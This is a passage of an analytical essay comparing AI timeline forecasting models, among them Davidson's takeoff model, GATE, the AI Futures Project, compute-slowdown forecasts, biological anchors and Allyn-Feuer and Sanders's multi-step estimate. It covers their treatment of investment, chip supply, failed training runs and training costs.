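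The trigger for the wake-up can also move in the wrong direction. The code calculates the compute needed for each share of tasks from only two inputs, the requirement for AGI and the gap between 20% and 100% of tasks. If a user assumes that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than Davidson thought, but keeps the requirement for 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP, the formula lowers the requirement for the easiest 5% from about 4 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The wake-up then comes about two and a half years earlier. A user who expects a lack of data to hold up the later tasks therefore gets an earlier investment boom, although in reality a disappointing plateau might drive investors away.

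In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a referee raises a more basic objection to the lack of deployment lags. Davidson had partly allowed for the difficulty of putting weak AI to work by narrowing the compute gap between weak AI and AGI. The referee accepts that adding lags and narrowing the gap both shorten the measured takeoff, but doubts that one can stand in for the other. Runaway growth in software needs each advance to feed into the next almost at once, so if putting a new system to work always takes some minimum time, growth can be fast but not runaway. Davidson replies in his discussion of limitations that he doesn't expect long lags in AI research or chip production, because these activities don't face customers and so meet less regulation and distrust. This is a fair answer about customers and regulators, but it doesn't address the time that experiments take.

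The same referee thinks AGI could well come sooner than the model predicts. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model works through a problem in steps, was a jump in ability that a smooth measure of algorithmic efficiency would miss. Gains from better algorithms may also grow with scale. From one comparison of two network designs, the referee calculates that the newer design's advantage would be about 150 times larger at 10³⁶ FLOP than at 10²⁴. Trent Kannegieter criticised the model for the opposite reason, giving Davidson five arguments for later dates.

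The referee also wanted the model to let companies make up for a smaller training run by giving the finished AI more time to think, and the published model includes this option. Davidson estimates that it could cut the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, and that it brings his best-guess date forward by about five years. A company that can't afford the largest run, or can't make it work, may therefore not need it.

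The model has had little testing, so it is hard to say who is right. The referee suggested starting it in 2012 and checking how well it predicts the next ten years, but conceded that its inputs already reflect some of that history. A re-run from 2025 at least allows a comparison with recent spending.

### GATE and the planner who knows the answer

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models investment as a decision instead of assuming a growth rate. At each moment, a single "social planner" divides the whole economy's output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital to maximise the present value of consumption over time. Larger training runs automate more tasks, which raises output and pays for more chips.

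The planner can't buy unlimited chips at today's price. Let x be the compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock, multiplied by a, which is roughly the time in which the stock can double without serious extra cost. The average cost of new compute, relative to its normal price, is then

((1 + x)^χ − 1) / (χx)

where χ sets how steeply costs rise. *GATE* considers values of χ above 2. For illustration, take χ = 3 and a = 1 year. Adding 10% to the stock in a year then costs about 10% more than the normal price per unit. Adding 100% costs 2.3 times the normal price, and adding 200% costs 4.3 times. Chips also lose value at about 30% a year, which makes it expensive to buy them long before they are useful.

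This formula represents a shortage as a high price. According to *GATE*, a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production, but the planner can always get more compute immediately by paying more. In a real shortage, some buyers have to wait however much they offer, so the model probably understates short delays even where it gets the cost right.

Research labour disappears into research spending. If S is software efficiency and R is spending on software research, then

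growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

A positive φ means that further improvements get harder to find, and λ sets how much extra money helps. Epoch AI suggests lowering λ to represent a shortage of human researchers. Doubling the budget raises the growth rate by 41% when λ is 0.5 and by 19% when λ is 0.25. Lowering λ captures diminishing returns but not the time it takes to hire and train people. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the model, points out that the model also omits how much compute goes to research experiments rather than training and everyday use.

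In the model, training is continuous. The largest run grows by whatever compute the planner adds at each moment, so it has no starting date, no waiting period and no chance of failure. Epoch AI defends this by arguing that the latest additions make up most of the total when compute grows exponentially, and that modern developers keep updating their models. This is reasonable for a trend over decades, but it means the model cannot be used to study whether an organisation can complete a particular run.

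The planner in the basic version of GATE has perfect foresight. It knows from the start how much compute will automate every task, so it can invest for years before the benefits appear and isn't deterred when a training run falls short. Cotra's investors, by contrast, only needed to believe that they had a good chance of success. GATE's planner also counts the benefits to the whole economy. Epoch AI warns that this may bias the results substantially upwards, because companies capture only part of the value of their research. Users can switch on an "R&D wedge", which reduces the return that the planner sees.

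GATE's spending path is therefore closer to an estimate of what would be worth spending, if its premises hold, than to a forecast of what companies will choose to spend. Actual spending could be higher, because the model leaves out competition, and rival firms racing for the same market might spend more than the planner would.

A second option makes the planner uncertain about how compute relates to automation. It considers several possible relationships, which look identical at first but level off at different points. Suppose it gives a 50% chance to full automation and 25% each to plateaus at 30% and 60% of tasks (these numbers are invented). Once AI passes the 30% mark, the planner rules out the lower plateau, and its confidence in full automation rises to 0.5/0.75, or 67%. After 60% it is certain. Each success makes the next investment easier to justify, which is a more believable account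 of willingness to spend than either a fixed curve or perfect foresight. But full automation always turns out to be possible in the model, so the planner's doubts can delay spending but never prove correct.

GATE also leaves out data, which Epoch AI says could make the model's automation dates too optimistic. Users can cap the size of training runs to simulate regulation.

### The AI Futures Project

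The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, pays closer attention to research inside a company. One milestone in its modelling is an "Automated Coder", an AI that can take over the programming work of an AI project. The group estimates the effective compute this needs using the "time horizon", a measure from the research organisation METR. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The group first simulates progress with human researchers only, which lets it plot the trend in horizons against effective compute instead of calendar dates. It then extends that trend to the horizon an Automated Coder would need. A separate schedule sets how much of the coding AI can automate along the way.

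Compute for experiments and research skill are both inputs. *Pseudocode for the model*, an undated draft of a takeoff simulation and not the published model, illustrates how they can interact. It starts with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments, each with its own expected gain in algorithmic efficiency. The time for one experiment is the sum of five parts:

experiment design + software design + programming + run time + analysis

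AI can shorten every part of an experiment except the run time, though it can make monitoring more efficient. Suppose the human work and the run each take four weeks. If AI makes the human work ten times faster, the experiment takes 4.4 weeks instead of eight, a speedup of only 1.8 times. A team can have at most three experiments in progress at once, which also limits how much waiting it can avoid.

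The draft models skill as "research taste". A team with taste T looks at T experiments drawn at random and picks the one with the highest expected gain relative to the time it takes. With T = 1, the team gets an average experiment. With T = 4, its pick is on average at about the 80th percentile, and with T = 9, at about the 90th. Better judgement therefore works like additional experiment compute, with diminishing returns. The draft covers the final training run in much less detail. Physical compute rises in the background, and each completed experiment improves the algorithms by its expected gain.

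The group's forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they take the willingness of developers and governments to proceed as given instead of modelling it. This is a legitimate way to forecast, but readers who want an unconditional probability for some date need to multiply the forecast probability by the chance that developers and governments don't hold back long enough to miss that date. The assumption excludes events such as the laboratories' pauses in 2026.

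The condition allows for ordinary delays. METR measures finished models, so its time-horizon trend already includes the time developers lost to bad experiments, late chips and abandoned runs. Adding another year for typical delays would count them twice. A forecaster who extends the trend should add a delay only if future obstacles will be worse than past ones. Cotra's method doesn't include these delays for the distant future, because brains and evolution provide no evidence of how often engineers fail.

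### What slower growth of compute would do

A slowdown in compute would be one such obstacle. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much it would delay longer time horizons. They split research compute into training compute, C, and experiment compute, E. Better algorithms multiply the effect of training compute by A, and the model assumes that experiments are the only input that improves A. New ideas get harder to find as A rises, so in the long run A grows at a fixed fraction of the rate at which E grows. The result for the time horizon, Y, is

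growth of Y = k × (growth of C + r × growth of E)

where k is the percentage rise in the horizon for each 1% of extra training compute, and r is the growth in algorithms for each unit of growth in experiment compute. If C and E grow at the same rate, the right-hand side becomes k × (1 + r) times that rate. With their estimates of about 0.45 for k and 0.95 for r, the horizon grows about 0.9 times as fast as compute. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

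The slowdown has such a large effect because it leads to both smaller training runs and fewer experiments. The two contribute almost equally when r is close to 1. In Cotra's model, by contrast, algorithms would keep improving at the same rate even if spending stopped growing.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether k is constant using two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each containing models of different sizes with nearly the same algorithms. Within each model family and benchmark, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation in logarithmic horizons, and about 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. The line flattens somewhat at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues don't treat the evidence as decisive.

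The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, as reported in 2025, and assumes that growth then stays at its 2029–2030 rate. Compute growth stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then slows. As a result, an AI with a time horizon of one month at 50% reliability arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives only two years late, because more of the progress towards it happens before the slowdown. If the flattening in the test data is real, the delay for the one-week horizon grows to seven years.

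These delays are larger than those from a botched run. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, explains that long forecasts depend far more on the doubling time than on the starting point. Its example begins with a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. A one-month horizon is about eight doublings away, or 4.8 years. If a mistake cut the starting horizon in half, the forecast would slip by one doubling, or 218 days. If the doubling time itself doubled, the forecast would slip by another 4.8 years. A setback that a laboratory can repair therefore moves the forecast date much less than a lasting shortage of chips, money or experiments.

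Adding research staff to the model changes little because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate that labour carries about two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic research at OpenAI, and they assume that its staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then lowers the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same formula, if compute stopped growing and hiring continued, the horizon would grow at only about a tenth of its usual rate.

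The forecasts depend mainly on whether AI can replace the missing compute. The basic model assumes that labour, human or artificial, isn't what limits algorithmic research, so it excludes a burst of progress from software alone, which Davidson's model allows. The METR paper takes a middle position. It expects limits on compute to slow the growth of horizons somewhat, with more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss. It also considers substantial automation of AI research likely once horizons reach tens of hours, which would shorten the remaining time to a one-month horizon.

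Recent data has weakened the assumption by Whitfill and colleagues that the time horizon grew at a constant rate, doubling every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although it later revised some recent values downwards. If compute growth didn't speed up to match, something else contributed, and a compute slowdown would delay progress less than the model predicts. The faster doubling also already makes the forecast's calendar dates doubtful. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario mainly illustrative, and its more durable result is that the hardest milestones are delayed the most.

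In the table, "in the trend" means that a model extends past results which already include the usual amount of the barrier.

| Barrier | Biological anchors (2020) | Full Takeoff Model (2023) | GATE (2025) | AI Futures Project | Compute-slowdown model (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to spend | Modelled: fixed curve | Modelled: faster after wake-up | Modelled: planner's choice | Assumed as a condition | Folded into OpenAI's projections |
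| Chip supply | Omitted | Modelled: factory lag, slow growth of total spending | Modelled: rising cost, no waiting | Folded into the path of compute | Folded into OpenAI's projections |
| Data and training environments | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Folded in: in the trend | Folded in: in the trend |
| Compute for experiments | Folded into project cost | Modelled | Omitted | Modelled | Modelled |
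| Research staff | Folded into project cost | Modelled | Folded into research spending | Modelled, with skill | Modelled in a variant only |
| Failed or badly run training | Cost folded in, delay omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Folded in: in the trend | Folded in: in the trend |
| Decision to hold back | Omitted | Omitted | Optional cap on runs | Excluded by the condition | Omitted |

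## The objection that forecasts assume unlimited willingness and competence

A company that could pay for a training run may decide against it, and a company that goes ahead may fail. A forecast that takes the affordability date as the date of TAI leaves out both possibilities. Written out for a given year, the chance of TAI is

P(affordable) × P(someone tries, given that) × P(someone succeeds, given that they try)

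and the forecast sets the last two terms to one. If they were 80% and 70% (invented figures), Cotra's 47% by 2050 would drop to 26%.

Davidson's more elaborate model has the same gap, since any firm in it with enough compute and good enough algorithms ends up with a working system. The gap matters most for training runs of record size, the kind these forecasts concern. Managers have to commit the money before anyone has seen a run that large succeed, and engineers have to get it right at full scale after practising only on smaller runs. A firm can also pay researchers generously without any of them finding the method it needs.

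### Whether compute is the bottleneck

Karnofsky raised a version of the objection in his summary of Cotra's report. He originally wrote that, on her assumptions, paying for the compute would be enough to develop TAI, but then countered that a project also needs researchers, experiments and a way to give the AI a huge number of tries at the task.

A commenter replied that this misdescribed the assumption. Cotra assumes that compute is the bottleneck, not that it is all a project needs. In her model, projects spend a billion dollars or more on compute for a single run by about 2025. The commenter found it quite plausible that anyone with that much money could also afford the data and researchers for at least one transformative task. Many tasks would qualify, some because they would transform the economy directly and others because they would soon lead to AIs that could. For compute not to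 be the bottleneck, a shortage of something else would have to hold up every one of these tasks.

Karnofsky changed his summary to say that TAI "would (likely) follow" from paying for the compute, and removed the words "But in fact" from the start of the next point. He made the change only on his own website, because editing the copy on the discussion forum could cause bugs, so readers of the two versions may get different ideas of what Cotra assumed. He agreed with the general direction of the commenter's argument about the many tasks, but still thought that AI would have to become much more capable, and probably either quite general or able to learn from far fewer examples.

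The commenter was unsure about that last condition. A chatbot that talks to millions of people a day might keep up with changes in the world even if it learns little from each conversation. If so, a rich company could make up for a weakness in the method by buying more data and compute.

Karnofsky also considers the possibility that AI needs some fundamental advance. He argues that Cotra's dates would be too early only if researchers couldn't make the necessary breakthroughs in the coming decades, even with a great deal of money and talent entering the field and everyone able to see which weakness is holding it back. This is a decent argument about 2050, but a much weaker one about any particular five-year period. A company may be able to afford a training run before the necessary breakthrough has been made.

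### What the reply leaves unproved

The commenter's argument makes it likely that data and salaries cost little compared with compute. But a forecaster needs compute to be the last requirement met, and an inexpensive requirement can still be met late. People also call compute the bottleneck when they mean that more of it would speed up progress today. That may well be true, but it doesn't show which requirement will be met last in 2040.

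Uncertainty about the dates weakens the reply further. Suppose compute has a 50% chance of being affordable by 2050, and everything else has an 80% chance of being ready by then (the 80% is invented). Although compute looks like the bottleneck, the chance of having both by 2050 is 40% if the two are independent. Depending on how they are related, it could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, and it reaches 50% only if everything else is ready in every case where compute is affordable.

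Higher spending should push the figure towards the top of that range, since a world that spends heavily on chips will probably spend heavily on research too. But compute could also become affordable early because chip prices fell faster than expected. Researchers would then have had less time and would be less likely to be ready.

The reply also doesn't address willingness. A board that can afford the chips, data and staff still needs a reason to pay for them, and Cotra's curve depends on firms believing that they have a good chance of success. Finally, having many candidate tasks helps only if different obstacles hold up different tasks, not if all of them need the same missing technique.

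### Ten steps to cheap AGI

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) break the route to advanced AI into a chain of steps and estimate the probability of each. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. At the time, Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI, so neither was hostile to the technology.

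The contest defined AGI as something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take this to mean that such systems must be in large-scale use by 2043, doing most human jobs, including physical ones, for under $25 an hour. A superhuman AI that cost too much to run wouldn't count, so their target is harder to meet than a successful training run.

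Each probability in the table is conditional on the steps above it. The running products and the last column are additions to their figures.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running product | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% | Training |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% | Training |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% | Running costs |
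| Industry develops cheap, good robots and makes them in quantity | 60% | 2.3% | Robots |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% | Running AGIs at scale |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% | Disruption |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% | Disruption |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% | Disruption |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% | Disruption |
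| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% | Disruption |

Only the first two steps are mainly about training, and their combined probability is 24%. If both were certain, the final figure would still be only 1.7%. The headline number is therefore much weaker evidence about whether anyone can train such a system than a quick reading suggests.

The lowest single estimate is the 16% for running costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain's computation at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s and give an 80% chance that AGI will need an amount within four orders of magnitude of that. They think today's hardware is about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than a brain, and they expect it to improve by no more than two orders of magnitude in 15 years. Cotra's figure for the brain was 10¹⁵, at least a hundred thousand times lower. Anyone who prefers her figure can reject the 16% regardless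 of how competent they think AI companies are.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that nobody yet knows how to build transformative AGI, though progress is promising. They give fast learning a 40% probability because many human skills take years to acquire and people learn them from the consequences of their own actions. An AI would need new ways to simulate that experience or gather it in parallel.

Two of the later steps concern willingness. Governments may regulate AI once people fear for their jobs and safety, and an expensive superintelligent AI may itself warn people to slow down. Multiplying the probabilities for these two steps by those for the training steps gives 15%, the closest the paper comes to estimating the probabilities that affordability forecasts set to one. The match is rough because all the paper's probabilities are for meeting a deadline, so the remaining 85% includes cases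 where everything works in 2044.

### Disputes over the multiplication

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that a product of ten probabilities is almost bound to be low. (Ten equally likely steps reach a joint probability of 10% only if each has a chance of about 79%.) They defend the method in advance by saying that they chose steps general enough to cover different routes to AGI, and that they estimated each step for a world already on its way there. In such a world, for instance, companies would be building chip factories and power stations much faster than now, so the 46% is well above the estimate they would give without that condition.

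Critics doubted that all the steps are necessary. People learn most physical skills within ten years, developers can copy a trained model as often as they like, and many copies can practise at once. One critic supposed that an hour-long task takes 10,000 rounds of practice, with many copies working in parallel in each round, which comes to a little over a year. Sanders answered that parallel copies help less when the AI has to learn from the real world. A computer can simulate and score a game of Go for almost nothing, while learning to drive takes fleets of cars and human supervisors. He added that if the algorithms arrive in 2038, only a few years remain for training. But he was open to a higher number, and agreed that the step would be much easier if AIs turned out to learn from few examples.

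Other critics objected to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose AGI depends on the sum of five independent quantities, each equally likely to be above or below average. The chance that all five are above average is 1/32, or about 3%, but the chance that their sum is above average is 50%, since a good result on one can make up for a poor result on another. Algorithms, running costs and chip production seem to compensate for one another in this way. Better algorithms need fewer chips, so judging separately whether each factor is good enough misses cases where one is excellent and another mediocre.

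Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had multiplied conditional probabilities, which allow for correlation between the steps. This doesn't fully answer the example, because the quantities in it are already independent and conditioning changes nothing. The product gives the probability that every step succeeds, which is not the probability of transformative AI if success at one step can make up for failure at another. The paper partly allows for such substitution by averaging over a wide range of compute needs when it estimates running costs and chip production. The critic who gave the example accepted that he had been unfair about running costs, but he still couldn't tell what the first two probabilities were supposed to measure.

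The same critic noticed that self-driving cars served as evidence for several steps. Their slow progress might show that the algorithms are poor, that the cars have too little computing power, or that learning from the real world takes a long time. Because any one of these would explain the slow progress, counting it against each step makes the overall estimate too pessimistic.

The steps in the second half of the table also depend on one another. The 70% for war rests largely on Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, but the step before the disruptions already assumes an enormous expansion of chip production, which would probably happen in more than one place. Sanders called this a great criticism and said their estimate might rely too much on where factories are today.

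The critic also complained that the list includes events that could derail progress but none that could get it back on track. The critic suggested three: an international race, scientific breakthroughs by an AGI that is still too expensive for general use, and an investment boom. Giving each a 5% probability raises the total from 0.4% to about 14%, and giving each 1% raises it to about 3%. Sanders accepted that including them would be reasonable and would give much higher numbers. The 5% figure has no better foundation than the figures in the table, and the critic granted that progress would be hard to recover once the world was decades behind schedule. But because adding three unlikely events can raise the estimate thirtyfold, it doesn't support much confidence that the true figure is below 1%.

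Sanders asked his critics for their own probabilities within the framework, but some declined because they couldn't tell what several of the steps meant. Despite his late dates, he argued that only willingness to spend limits how many people AI companies hire, since millions of clever people don't work on AI and the companies could hire more of them but don't. He therefore agrees with the commenter who told Karnofsky that money can buy the researchers.

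### Research, data and chip supply

In *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, Trent Kannegieter accepts the feedback loop in Davidson's model, where better AI attracts investment and speeds up research, but argues that it will run more slowly than Davidson expects. His most precise argument is that extra research effort yields less than Davidson assumes. Davidson's model raises research effort to a power below one, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With Davidson's default power of 0.7, ten times the effort counts as five times. Kannegieter cites a study of machine learning research that puts the power between 0.02 and 0.13. At 0.1, ten times the effort counts as only 1.26 times.

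Kannegieter finds that, with Davidson's best-guess settings, assuming research barely responds to extra effort delays full automation from 2040 to 2045. A reader who tried the same change got a delay of two years with aggressive settings and three with his own. These delays are surprisingly small for an assumption that sounds so damaging to the forecast.

It is also unclear whether the lower power is right. Kannegieter expects AI research to be unusually wasteful because naive investors fund hopeless projects, and because rival companies and countries chase the same results. Readers objected that plenty of research fields have all of these problems. He partly conceded the point, but maintained that a boom as lucrative as AI attracts more naive investors. Another objection is that the penalty shouldn't apply to an AI that doubles the speed of each existing researcher, because it adds no new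 people to get in each other's way. The model also can't represent a benefit of duplication, which is that when two companies chase the same result, half the work may be wasted but the field no longer stops if one company fails.

Kannegieter observes that Davidson's formula for effective compute has no term for data quality. He thinks machine-written text on the web, copyright lawsuits and publishers withdrawing their material could each set developers back, perhaps by years, though he doesn't derive a figure.

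Kannegieter also doubted that adding compute to the models of 2020 would ever produce reliable abstract reasoning. He based this partly on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles on which the best program had scored 31% by November 2023, while people averaged 84%. That evidence is out of date, because OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on the first version of the test in December 2024 when run with a great deal of compute. This doesn't quite refute him, since o3 also relied on newer training methods and he had said that someone would eventually find the missing advances. But he expected the need for such advances to delay progress for an unknown time, and on this test the delay was little more than a year.

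The risk to chip supply is easier to quantify. Kannegieter estimates that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would set the most advanced chips back by about 20 months, the time other manufacturers would need to catch up with TSMC. He cites a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that gave a full-scale invasion a 40% chance by 2035. Multiplying the two gives an expected delay of eight months. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders instead give war a 30% chance of preventing AGI by 2043. The estimates differ partly because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include wars beyond Taiwan. They also expect AGI, if it comes by 2043, to come near the end of the period, when there is no time left to absorb a delay.

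### The search for cheaper methods

Critics who say that compute isn't enough usually conclude that TAI will come later than the forecasts predict. Yudkowsky agrees that compute isn't the deciding factor, but he concludes that TAI will probably come sooner. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviews his argument and the replies to it.

The essay introduces the problem with an imaginary Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will travel through space. He notices that the moon travels through space, measures it, and works out when ships will be as big. If ship size doubles every 18 years from 1858, the answer is 2052. His mistake is to extrapolate ship size, which he can measure, when the obstacle is that nobody understands rockets.

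According to *Biological Anchors*, Cotra answers that compute and understanding can substitute for each other. A programmer with unlimited compute and no insight could play perfect Go by searching every possible game, or could re-run evolution until something intelligent appeared. Better understanding reduces the compute required, and her model already includes this as algorithmic progress. If this is right, a company that doesn't know the best method can still succeed by paying for the extra compute that a worse one needs.

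People disagree sharply about how far this objection goes. One commenter on the paper by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imagined training a model with 10⁵⁰ FLOP, a billion times Cotra's figure for evolution, to predict all recorded human data and play every computer game. He gave this an 80% chance of producing AGI with 2023 algorithms and a 50% chance with 2013 algorithms, after some ordinary tuning. Sanders put the chance of success on the first try at 0.0%, to the nearest tenth of a percent. Forecasts of budgets or chip prices would not resolve this disagreement.

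Yudkowsky disputes the rate at which forecasts assume more compute can substitute for better understanding. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every two or three years, then researchers with the methods of 2006 and about fifty times the compute should have been able to match any deep learning result of 2021. He finds this absurd, because deep networks barely worked in 2006. He argues that the builders of AGI will use a different method that consumes compute in a different way, rather than a more efficient version of today's method.

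*Biological Anchors* reproduces figures on chess from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Modern algorithms would have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less compute than the winner used, and modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a thousandfold, so hardware mattered more for reaching the 1995 standard. Software mattered more for reaching the 2015 standard, because 1995 algorithms can't reach it on any practical amount of hardware. Nobody has reached the standard of TAI yet, so the second comparison seems more relevant. It suggests that a company with a large budget and the wrong method could fail.

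Mark Xu argues that more compute improves each method within a certain range, beyond which returns diminish steeply, and that new methods extend the range. Carl Shulman adds that researchers generally develop new methods once they have enough compute to experiment with, and that compute has grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers has grown by only a few. Within the terms of the exchange, this is the best defence of affordability forecasts that I know of. Knowledge may be essential, but if it reliably follows compute after a short wait, the date when the compute becomes available still predicts the date of the result. Vanessa Kosoy restated the argument approvingly but was suspicious of the assumption that compute and performance would keep the same smooth relation across very different methods.

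An unforeseen method might not be cheap either, because it could have hidden costs. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010 by comparing computers with brains. Computers reached the processing power he expected on time, but human-level AI did not follow, partly because he had ignored the cost of training. Yudkowsky replies that current training is more like evolution, which finds good designs by blind trial, than like a child, who learns a lot from each experience, and that better methods will be more like the child. Cotra's median estimates are 10⁴¹ FLOP for evolution and 10²⁸ FLOP for one lifetime. Moving a tenth of the way from the first to the second, on a logarithmic scale, would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 20, which would more than make up for several ruined training runs.

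### Many attempts and one missing ingredient

Much of the dispute turns on whether one failure makes the next more likely. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Now suppose that every attempt needs the same ingredient, such as a training method that nobody has found. It exists with probability s, and if it does, each attempt succeeds with probability q. The chance of at least one success becomes

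s × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

which can never exceed s. The table uses invented numbers, with p = 30%, s = 60% and q = 50%, so that a single attempt has the same 30% chance in both cases.

| Attempts | Independent failures | One shared ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 58% |
| 10 | 97% | 60% |

Someone who saw only one attempt couldn't tell the two cases apart. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 3% in one case and 40% in the other.

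If failures are independent, even a clumsy organisation is likely to train transformative AI fairly soon after it can first afford an attempt. At Cotra's rates, effective compute per run grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a company that can just afford one attempt this year can afford two next year, six in the third year and 15 in the fourth, if it keeps raising its budget as Cotra assumes. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the cumulative chance rises from 10% in the first year to 27%, 61% and 92% in the next three. Very low competence therefore delays success by about two or three years. This estimate is too optimistic, because 15 attempts by the same staff in the same year will share many of their mistakes, and staff take time to learn from a failure.

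When every attempt depends on the same ingredient, which may be missing, each failure lowers the estimated chance that the next attempt will succeed. After three failures in the second case, the chance that the ingredient is missing has risen from 40% to 84%, and the next attempt has only an 8% chance of success. If failures were independent, that chance would still be 30%. Investors who suspect a common cause would be right to stop paying for full-size runs and fund research instead. A lack of competence can therefore make investors less willing to fund training runs even if their tolerance for risk hasn't changed.

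Researchers may still find the missing ingredient later. If they have a 10% chance of finding it each year, the median wait is about six and a half years. Once they have it, five attempts a year with a 50% chance each give a 97% chance of at least one success in the first year. Doubling the number of attempts would therefore gain almost nothing, while doubling the yearly chance of discovery would cut the median wait to about three years.

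These two cases explain much of the misunderstanding. The commenter who answered Karnofsky relied on there being many separate tasks, where success at any one would be enough. If each of ten tasks has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. The first two steps in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's table are discoveries that the whole field either makes or doesn't, so it is correct to multiply their probabilities however many companies are trying. Rival laboratories use similar methods and buy chips from the same few suppliers, so their failures are unlikely to be fully independent. Their similarity also means that when one laboratory finds what was missing, the others can probably use it before long.

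## What training runs and the research behind them cost

How many training runs a company can afford depends on what each run costs and how much research it has to pay for first. Developers rarely publish either figure, so outsiders estimate both from chip counts and prices. In 2026, outsiders could also use the documents that a few AI companies filed before going public.

### Three ways to price a run

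Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated costs for 41 models from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by compute when it came out. Their preferred method starts with what the chips, servers and network cost to buy, and charges the run for the value this hardware loses while training lasts. They assume that it loses value as fast as newer chips improve, at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a chip that came out a year ago is worth about 72% of its purchase price. For each chip type, the cost is then

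amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss (0.14 × ln 10). Electricity comes on top.

This method gives a cost of $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, a twentieth of the roughly $800 million it cost to buy the hardware. To see why, suppose for illustration that the run began two years after the chips came out and lasted three months. The hardware would have been worth about $420 million at the start, and the run would have used up 8% of that, or $34 million. Electricity brings the total close to $40 million. Across the models in the study, the purchase price is 10 to 100 times the amortised cost.

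The second method multiplies chip-hours by the public price of renting a chip. It gives costs about twice as high on average as the first, because large developers own their chips or have private contracts at lower prices. Cotra also worked from rental prices, so a billion dollars in her model is closer to half a billion of amortised cost.

The two methods give similar growth rates. Since 2016, the amortised cost of the largest runs has grown 2.4-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), and the rental cost has grown 2.5-fold. The amortised rate rises to about threefold if models trained on Google's own chips are excluded. Cottier and colleagues had to guess what those chips cost because Google doesn't sell them. They projected that a run would cost a billion dollars by the start of 2027, because a cost of $40 million in March 2023 would grow to about $1.1 billion by then at 2.4-fold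 a year.

### Chips, staff and electricity

On average, AI chips make up 44% of the amortised cost of a final training run, the rest of the servers 29%, the network connecting them 17% and electricity 9%. A company that can pay for the chips can therefore pay for the electricity, though it may still have trouble getting a grid connection. The estimates leave out the cost of buildings and of acquiring data.

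Cottier and colleagues used a third method to estimate the full cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. They multiplied the compute of each final run by 1.2 to 4 to allow for experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. They estimated staff costs from the number of people credited on each model's paper, the fraction of their time they spent on the model and typical pay at AI companies, with a median of $330,000 a year including shares.

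Staff account for 29 to 49% of development costs, hardware for 47 to 64% and electricity for 2 to 6%. The staff range is uncertain because the estimates for three of the models assume that a typical contributor worked a fifth of full-time hours on the project. Gemini Ultra's 49% may be too high because its paper credits 941 people.

The staff share changed little between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so spending on people seems to have kept pace with spending on chips. The number of contributors rose from 25 to 284, and the cost of hardware over the whole development rose from $4 million to $90 million. These figures measure staff costs, so they give little indication of how hard it is to find people who can do the work.

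### Estimates for newer models

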